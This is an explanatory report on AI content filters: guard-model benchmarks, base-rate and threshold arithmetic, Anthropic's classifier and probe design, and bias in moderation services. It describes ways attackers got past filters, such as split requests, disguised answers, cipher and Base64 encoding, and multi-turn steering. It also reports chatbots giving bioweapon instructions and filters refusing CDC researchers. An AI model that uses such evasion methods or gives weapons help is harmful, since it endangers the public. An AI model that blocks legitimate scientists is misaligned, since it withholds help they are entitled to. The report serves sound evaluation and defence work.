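The oldest filters are word rules, which use ordinary software to look for forbidden words or patterns. They cost almost nothing to run and take a tiny fraction of a second. They work well for text with a fixed form, such as a bank account number, but badly when the harm depends on meaning. A rule against "kill" would block a tenant who asks how to kill mould. Word rules would also miss a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children, an example from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), because it contains no slur or swear word.

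A small classifier learns its policy only from labelled examples. One detector of hostile prompts has 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whereas most guard models have billions. It runs fast and needs little computing power, but if the city changes the policy, somebody has to label new examples and retrain it.

Guard models cost more to run but handle context better. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine families of guard models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Four of the nine accept user-defined risk categories. The other five have fixed categories, which may not include risks such as bad advice about housing benefit.

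A general model can apply any policy that fits in its instructions, so the city could change the rules by editing a paragraph. However, *What I've learned using decision models* (Lorica, 2026) notes that generating a response adds delay and cost, and that the model's reported confidence may be unreliable. Specialised services have recently reduced the delay. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that the small GPT-6 Luna model chooses from a fixed set of answers up to ten times faster through the Decisions API than through the company's usual interface. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure how accurately the model would filter.

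| Kind of filter | Cost and speed | Changing the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rules | Almost free, immediate | Edit the list | Ignore meaning and context |
| Small classifier | Cheap, fast | Label new examples and retrain | Tied to one task |
| Guard model | Moderate | Edit the categories in some models, retrain others | May not cover the application's own risks |
| General model with a policy | Highest, usually slowest | Edit the instructions | Sensitive to how the instructions are worded |

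Developers often combine these filters, for instance by running a lightweight filter on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on doubtful cases (a cascade), or by adding probes that read the model's internal activity.

Models used as filters can be very sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Hu asked models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the two letters. In four of twelve comparisons, the swap changed a model's main type of error from false alarms to misses, or vice versa. A policy that worked in one prompt therefore needs retesting whenever the prompt changes, even if the policy stays the same.

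### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the city installs a filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a month it produces these results:

harmful conversations caught = 200 × 90% = 180

harmless conversations flagged = 99,800 × 1% = 998

share of flags that are right = 180 ÷ (180 + 998) = 15%

About 85% of the filter's alarms are false, although it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations. There are 499 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the filter raises about five false alarms for each harmful conversation.

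Even if the filter caught all 200 harmful conversations, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17%. To make half of the flags correct without catching more harmful conversations, the city would have to cut the filter's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.18%.

The same filter would look excellent on a typical benchmark. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, it would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, and 99% of its flags would be right, even though its error rates are unchanged. The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on how common harm is, so precision measured on a balanced benchmark does not carry over to a live product.

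The effect of 998 false alarms depends on what the application does with flagged conversations. If it blocks them all, 998 tenants a month lose a legitimate answer. If it escalates them, caseworkers have about 39 conversations a day to read, of which six are harmful. The filter wrongly flags about 5.5 conversations for each harmful one it catches, so blocking is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than losing about 5.5 legitimate ones.

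### Moving the threshold

The city can change this ratio without changing the filter. The settings below are invented, like the rest of the example, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful caught, of 200 | Harmless flagged, of 99,800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 3% | 190 | 2,994 | 6% |
| Middle | 10% | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% |
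| High | 30% | 0.2% | 140 | 200 | 41% |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 40 more harmful conversations and flags 798 more harmless ones, or 20 for each extra catch. Going on to the low threshold catches only ten more and flags 1,996 more, or 200 for each. If the city thinks a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, it should choose the middle setting. Hu writes the same reasoning as a formula for the average cost per item:

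cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the general models Hu compared, one that missed 54% of harmful items did best by this formula when harm was rare, because it raised few false alarms. When Hu gave a miss ten times the weight of a false alarm, models that missed fewer harmful items did better, so no single ranking of filters can suit every application.

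The city could use two thresholds instead of choosing one. It would block every conversation above the high threshold (140 harmful and 200 harmless) and send those between the high and middle thresholds to a caseworker. The caseworker would read 838 conversations a month to find 40 harmful ones. Nobody in that group would be automatically refused a legitimate answer, but they would have to wait for it.

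A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of harm only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items with that score are harmful. All six general models that Hu examined were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by a single fitted number, cut the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. It leaves the order of the items unchanged, so it does not correct a filter that ranks harmless texts above harmful ones.

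Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose the city calibrates its filter on a set that is half harmful, and live conversations differ from that set only in the share of harm. In that set, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. In live use, where the starting odds are 1 to 499, the same score means odds of 9 to 499, or a probability of 1.8%.

The order matters more when people review the doubtful cases. Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if a person would handle them, and measured the errors on the rest. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B, because OLMo was confident about many of its mistakes. No city could have people read half of 100,000 conversations, so in practice they would review a much smaller share, which would probably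 remove fewer errors.

### The ten-model test on public and new prompts

Researchers outside the companies that make guard models have compared the models on the same items in several benchmarks. These measure how well the models classify the items, not harm to users.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts, giving each prompt to each model once. A correct guard would block 935 of the prompts and allow the other 510. Most of the 1,445 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which present a doubtful request as academic research or corporate security work. The last two columns of the table give accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right.

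| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
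| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on the new prompts. There were only 145 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop.

Part of the drop in the table comes from the share of harmful prompts, which was about 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. A guard that allows nearly everything will score worse on the new set even if the new attacks are no harder to detect. Llama Guard's overall rates predict about 51% accuracy on the public mix and 27% on the new mix, close to what Young found, so its drop shows very little about new attacks. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts 83% on the new prompts, so its fall to 33.8% has some other cause.

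One possible explanation is contamination, where the test prompts or close copies of them were in the training data. Another is overfitting, where the guard has learned features of the public prompts, such as blunt requests for malware, that are missing when someone phrases the same request as part of a security audit. Either would produce this result, and Young accepts that the test can't prove contamination.

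The labels may be a third cause. Young's harmful prompts include a plea for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. In another category, where the guards' recorded errors were mostly misses, one prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard designed to detect crime and violence would let both through, and many builders would want it to. These categories are small, but they show that a recorded miss can reflect a disagreement about which prompts to block. Young also wrote the prompts to get past the guards, so the 33.8% should be read as a result against one person's attacks rather than a forecast for live traffic.

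Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on new prompts than on public ones. This is poor advice for most products, because that model's accuracy was already low on the public prompts and it failed to allow a third of harmless prompts. IBM's later Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did far better on the public prompts and almost as well on the new ones, where the difference was within the margin of error.

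The test also found that two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which error rates alone would not show. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. One of them wrote the fake news article that a prompt had requested. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss, though the text can reach a user only if the application displays the guard's output. A well-built application reads only the verdict, but its developers still have to decide what happens when there is none. Blocking by default would refuse a legitimate user every time this fault occurred.

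Young's counts for the separate sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. An error of that size among the harmless prompts would not explain the leading model's sharp drop in performance, but small differences between models are less reliable.

### Guard models against general models

Hu's *Safety-Flag* examines whether a builder needs a dedicated guard. It combines seven public benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, and gives the same items to guards and general models. The comparison between the two groups leaves out one benchmark because it covers everyday moral judgements, which content guards are not built to make.

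| Filter | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Every guard had fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's 50.2% is largely due to its policy covering only four categories (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), while one of the benchmarks uses fourteen. WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance between false alarms and misses, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six benchmarks.

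False alarm rates varied widely among the general models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 82% of the harmless items in these six benchmarks, and the average without it was about 23%. OLMo-2-7B had a false alarm rate of 11%, lower than two of the guards. Hu also ran two small OpenAI models on all seven benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini had a false alarm rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9%, and GPT-5.4 mini had 9.7% and 19.4%. Guards therefore did better on average, but a builder who compared a particular guard with a particular general model could find the opposite. The open general models are also small and fairly old. The results don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would do with a carefully written policy.

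The harmless items were deliberately hard to classify. One benchmark consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so false alarm rates should be lower on everyday questions about rent. The items are in English, and Hu doesn't break the errors down by group or dialect, so it is unclear who would be harmed by the false alarms.

### Filtering prompts, reasoning and answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a filter a third text to check. In one example from *TRACE*, a user asks how to hide a chemical spray from airport security. The model describes ways to do it in its reasoning, then refuses in its answer. The refusal doesn't remove those methods from the reasoning, which matters if the application shows or stores it. If the application discards the reasoning, blocking the conversation would stop a safe answer.

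Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on reasoning and answers from four models. Two of the four had been edited to suppress refusals, which gave the researchers enough harmful text to test with. Three other models labelled every text by majority vote. People relabelled an item only when no model in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation, so the scores mostly measure how well the guard models agree with other language models.

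The guards' average F1 scores were 75.8 on prompts, 66.3 on reasoning and 70.5 on answers. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, and 100 is perfect. Given the proportions of harmful text in *TRACE*, a filter that flagged every item would score roughly 70 on prompts, 63 on reasoning and 62 on answers, so the guards beat that baseline by only about 3 to 9 points. The higher baseline for prompts partly explains why the guards scored best on them.

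The most balanced guard for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the most balanced for both reasoning and answers. It missed 13.7% of harmful reasoning and wrongly flagged 15.8% of harmless reasoning, while for answers the rates were 10.6% and 14.8%. Reasoning seems to be the hardest to judge, perhaps because a model may discuss a harmful method at length while rejecting it.

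Simple codes defeated nearly all of the filters. When users disguised their requests with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or a standard computer encoding called Base64, YuFeng-XGuard's score on answers fell from 86 to 35. A word rule could help, since few tenants have a reason to write to the housing assistant in Base64.

Some guards also explain their verdicts, which could save a caseworker time. Wu and colleagues measured how much the wording of these explanations overlapped with the passages that the labelling models had quoted, and the best score was 15 out of 100. This measure probably understates how useful the explanations are, because a sound explanation in different words would also score badly.

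The results of *TRACE* differ in places from those of the other two tests. ShieldGemma blocked far too much harmless text in *TRACE*, but in the other tests it blocked very little and missed a lot of harmful text. Young found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were more accurate than the larger ones, while Wu and colleagues found that the larger ones scored higher. These disagreements may be due partly to differences in the test items and partly to how each researcher ran the models. In Young's test, the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy on the same items ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates.

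### What a buyer can infer from a published score

A high benchmark score shows that a filter can recognise the kind of harm in that benchmark, under its labels and the tester's settings. It is weak evidence that the filter will catch new attacks, especially when the benchmark is public. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on prompt-injection detectors, says that the well-known public datasets are almost certainly in the training data of every modern detector built on a large pretrained model. It also found that the false alarm rate was the figure most often missing from the published scores of competing products. Without that rate, a buyer can't tell a good detector from one that flags almost everything.

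A collapse on unseen prompts needs equally careful interpretation. *GuardNet* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that the 184-million-parameter detector mentioned earlier had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts, meaning that it caught no harmful ones. However, the detector's developers built it to find prompt injection, and the 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench, which consists mostly of direct requests for things like phishing emails. The overlap with public data may have inflated the perfect score, while the zero may largely reflect the change of task. Whether a prompt is unseen also depends on what a particular filter was trained on, and JailbreakBench was among the public sets in Young's test, where guards did comparatively well on it.

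Published error rates can at least rule out some plans. If YuFeng-XGuard had the same error rates on the housing assistant's answers as on those in *TRACE*, it would catch 179 of the 200 harmful conversations and flag about 14,700 harmless ones, and 1.2% of its flags would be correct. The real false alarm rate should be lower, because questions about housing benefit are milder than the texts in *TRACE*, but it would have to be about one-fifteenth of the *TRACE* rate to match the filter in the running example.

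The city can only find out by testing the filter on its own conversations. OpenAI's developer guide, quoted in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026), recommends setting thresholds with labelled examples from one's own application. Levin adds that stored records can serve as labels only if they are correct and measure the same thing as the filter. A tenant, for instance, may complain about a correct answer because she disliked it. Husain and Saha choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure the errors on another, since a threshold will look better than it is on the examples used to choose it.

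Misses are the harder error to count in live use. At the middle threshold, the filter lets through 98,822 conversations a month, 20 of them harmful, so a reviewer who picked conversations at random would read about 4,900 on average to find each miss. Reviewers can find borderline misses faster by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold. But the disguised requests in Young's test suggest that a new kind of attack may get a very low score. Part of the sample should therefore be random, and the city should also write its own harmful test cases.

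## Filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

A filter that misses one harmful answer in ten may be acceptable for advice about housing benefit, where the office can usually correct a mistake later, but it is much harder to accept for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". It also describes a 2023 demonstration in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen and got accurate instructions. A colleague took the unassembled parts to a White House meeting on biological risks.

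A city that rents a model would normally rely on the supplier to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The best-documented supplier filter is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company has tested against paid attackers and on real users' traffic.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which it defines as ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and produce detailed, specific answers. An attack that works on one question in ten would be of little use to someone without scientific training, who would need help with many steps and couldn't check whether the help was correct.

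The filter starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it allows topics such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids topics such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is allowed helps limit over-blocking.

Language models then produce most of the training data. A model that has not been trained to refuse writes questions for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these texts and combines them with known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. The researchers also add harmless texts collected from contractors. To cover a new threat, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real requests.

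They use this data to train two language models as filters. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the answer is finished.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the filter, and their best results don't all come from the same one. They invited 405 people to attack the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later ones.

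The researchers ran automated tests on the second version, which covered chemical weapons. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the filters. On production traffic, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In one attack on the first version, the filter detected the harmful answers, but a software fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each detection, so the attack initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

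### Reading an answer together with its prompt

Anthropic redesigned the system in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got through the two-filter design in further tests. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, so the prompt filter didn't recognise it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, which looked innocent to an answer filter that couldn't see the prompt.

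These attacks make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

The first change was a joint classifier, called an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This helps against split requests because the model often puts the pieces back together as it answers. It also helps against disguised answers because the prompt may explain the disguise. But a fairly large classifier has to check every answer, so filtering took about 50% more compute than with the two separate filters.

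### A cheap first stage

To reduce this overhead, the researchers used a cascade, in which a smaller classifier sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one that decides whether to refuse. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses some computing time but doesn't block an answer. However, attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the joint classifier. Much of this saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the new second-stage classifier on its own used only a third as much compute as the joint classifier. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the next step was to replace it with something that used less.

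### Probes on the model's internal activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model already computes them, the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with the dimensions of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

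At token t, the probe computes a raw score and converts it into a probability:

z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token from all of the model's layers. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant; both are learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b to get a raw score. The function σ converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1, with a raw score of 0 becoming 0.5.

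A single unusual token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) ÷ M

The system averages token scores over a window of M = 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of harm of about 4%, whereas the high-scoring token alone would give over 99.9%. If all sixteen tokens scored 2, the probability would be 88%. In live use, the system replaces the window with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one running value.

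Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange while it is still in progress. If an exchange begins with a harmless paragraph and later becomes harmful, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the probe's score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens with low scores then add very little to the penalty. The weighting still penalises confident false alarms heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm ends the answer.

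The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they hadn't used for training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with the larger classifier in the cascade. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. However, the researchers chose the mixing weights using the same data they reported results on, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

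In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the combined score is −0.6, or a probability of 35%. With a threshold of 50%, the answer would continue. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms. In practice, the system flags only about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

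### What the paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's on at least six of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Computing cost (two filters = 100) | Production traffic refused |
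|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The rates in the fourth column are less certain because they depend on very few discoveries. At the old system's rate, attackers would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they found one. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Combining the last three systems gives stronger evidence for reading prompt and answer together. Attackers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries to those systems, and the equivalent probability is below 5%.

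Even this calculation assumes that the queries are independent and the tests comparable. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. People may send more queries per discovery when queries are free, which would lower the rate even if the filter were no better.

Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the joint classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme managed this against the first cascade, but according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. This is good evidence that the bounty missed weaknesses that a more capable attacker could find.

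The researchers report about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system and no universal jailbreak, meaning that no attack got it to answer all eight questions. Elsewhere they describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk weakness would meet that definition. The person who found it needed 30 hours, which is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for an organised group.

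Anthropic's employees designed the filter, ran the tests and wrote the paper. They thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but give no separate results from those tests. The grading also adds uncertainty, because an answer that matches key details may not describe a procedure that would work. The tests cover only weapons questions, not harms such as bad advice about housing benefit.

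### Who loses legitimate answers

The common comparison of the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points reported in 2025 overstates how much the redesign reduced refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the two-filter design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the joint classifier and first cascade both refused less than the final system. The 0.05% was also measured during a month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, when refusals were not enforced.

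If nearly all traffic is harmless, this figure means that the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests flagged, can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong. The filter in the housing example wrongly flags 1%. But the miss rate can't be worked out from this figure.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused most often. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, 5% of those requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. One case can't establish how often this happens, but delaying these users could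 itself endanger public health.

### Multi-turn attacks on public chatbots

Constantin's July 2026 article, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They got past the safeguards within five turns by gradually steering the conversation.

The article's headline adds that attack success rates reached 88%. That number matches a result from a different test, in Cisco's own May report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang made 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 models from five companies, covering many kinds of harm, and success rates ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%. The highest rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, which is not one of the three chatbots in the July story. Rates for the Claude models were between 11% and 16%.

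The May report gives no attack success rate for biological weapons, and its averages are a poor estimate of one because rates varied widely by category. Among categories with enough attacks to compare, they ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Conley and Chang state that they measured the underlying models rather than products with content filters, so their figures don't test Constitutional Classifiers. But the figures do show why a filter should be tested on whole conversations, since multi-turn attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for single hostile prompts.

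The July tests are more relevant because they involved the public chatbots and biological weapons. They were also run by people outside the companies that make the chatbots. They show that the safeguards of all three could fail, but they don't contradict Anthropic's results, because getting some harmful information is much easier than getting detailed answers to six of eight questions. It may also be much less useful to an attacker. How serious the failures were depends on what the chatbots revealed.

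OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to its system card for GPT-5, released in 2025 and quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's risks and tests. The card describes a fast first classifier that decides whether content is related to biology. Biology content then goes to a check that takes more computation. A first stage that looks only for a topic has an easier task because it doesn't have to judge intent. But it also sends students' biology homework questions to the second check, and an attacker who disguises the topic may avoid that check.

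Reports from live use suggest that describing a filter is not enough to show that it works. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to July 25. The investigation found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Either the two-stage filter missed those conversations or it wasn't checking them.

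OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

These cases show that people ask for this kind of help and that some get answers, but not how many attacks filters have prevented. If nobody attempts an attack with a biological weapon, a filter may have stopped someone, or the people who asked may never have had the skill or intention to go further. A blocked request could come from a terrorist, a novelist or a paid tester. Measured harm is therefore almost useless as evidence that filters work, and builders have to rely on adversarial tests.

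### The release pause of November 2026

In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep pace with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) describes the aim as making the models harder for bad actors to misuse.

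Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. These are the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy without filters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that the company's current models remain available.

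The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider its current filters sufficient for its next models. This is compatible with the good results from January, because the same miss rate is more dangerous when a more capable model can give an attacker better help with each miss. The pause is costly, so it is more informative than a general statement of concern, but it provides no new error rates.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay that accompanied these measures, argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and on how they test them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and proposes blocking the release of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching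 improvements in safety. Under such a law, a developer's own bounty programme would no longer be the main evidence that its filter is good enough.

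## Unequal errors in filters and refusals

The filter in the running example flags 1% of harmless conversations, but this average can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that 19,960 of the month's 99,800 harmless conversations are in a minority dialect. The filter flags 3% of those and 0.5% of the other 79,840:

false alarms in the dialect = 19,960 × 3% = 599

false alarms in other conversations = 79,840 × 0.5% = 399

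total = 599 + 399 = 998

The total is the same as before, so a city that checked only the overall rate would see nothing wrong, even though the dialect accounts for 20% of harmless conversations and 60% of false alarms.

Flags are also correct at different rates in the two groups. Suppose that a fifth of the 200 harmful conversations are in the dialect, and that the filter catches 90% of the harmful conversations in each group. It would catch 36 in the dialect and 144 elsewhere. A caseworker who read every flagged conversation would find harm in 6% of those in the dialect and 27% of the others.

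### Equal false alarms and equal misses

A filter can have the same false alarm rate for every group, the same miss rate for every group, or both. Statisticians call the last case equalised odds. The filter above has equal miss rates but very unequal false alarm rates.

A single threshold may not give speakers of different dialects equal rates of both false alarms and misses. The filter might, for example, add 0.1 to the score of every conversation in the dialect because the grammar resembles that of abusive posts in its training data. A threshold of 0.5 would work like a threshold of 0.4 for tenants who use the dialect, giving them more false alarms and fewer misses. A separate threshold of 0.6 for the dialect would remove both gaps.

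The filter might instead be less accurate on the dialect, so that harmful and harmless conversations get similar scores. This follows from the example's numbers, because the filter catches the same share of harm in both groups but its false alarm rate is six times as high for the dialect. If the city raised the threshold for the dialect until the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, the filter would miss more than 10% of the harm in that group. To make both rates equal across the two groups, the city would need a better filter or would have to make the current one worse for everybody else.

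How a tester assigns conversations to groups also matters. The dialect example groups them by who is writing, but most published tests group texts by who they are about, so they provide less evidence of how a filter treats a group's own members.

### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services that score text for hate speech. They used four collections of labelled English text. The table gives results for two of them: HateXplain, which contains short posts with mostly explicit hate, and ToxiGen, which contains largely machine-written texts that demean groups without slurs or threats.

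| Service | Explicit: false alarm rate | Explicit: miss rate | Implicit: false alarm rate | Implicit: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google text moderation | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

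The miss rate of 33.2% given for OpenAI's service looks wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so the service's reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

The services blocked too much of the explicit collection and too little of the implicit one. Their false alarm rates on the short posts are higher than should be expected in everyday use. On a collection of longer comments, the false alarm rate was 7.5% for Amazon and 3.3% for Perspective.

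Some of the differences between groups were extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. Hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people more often went undetected.

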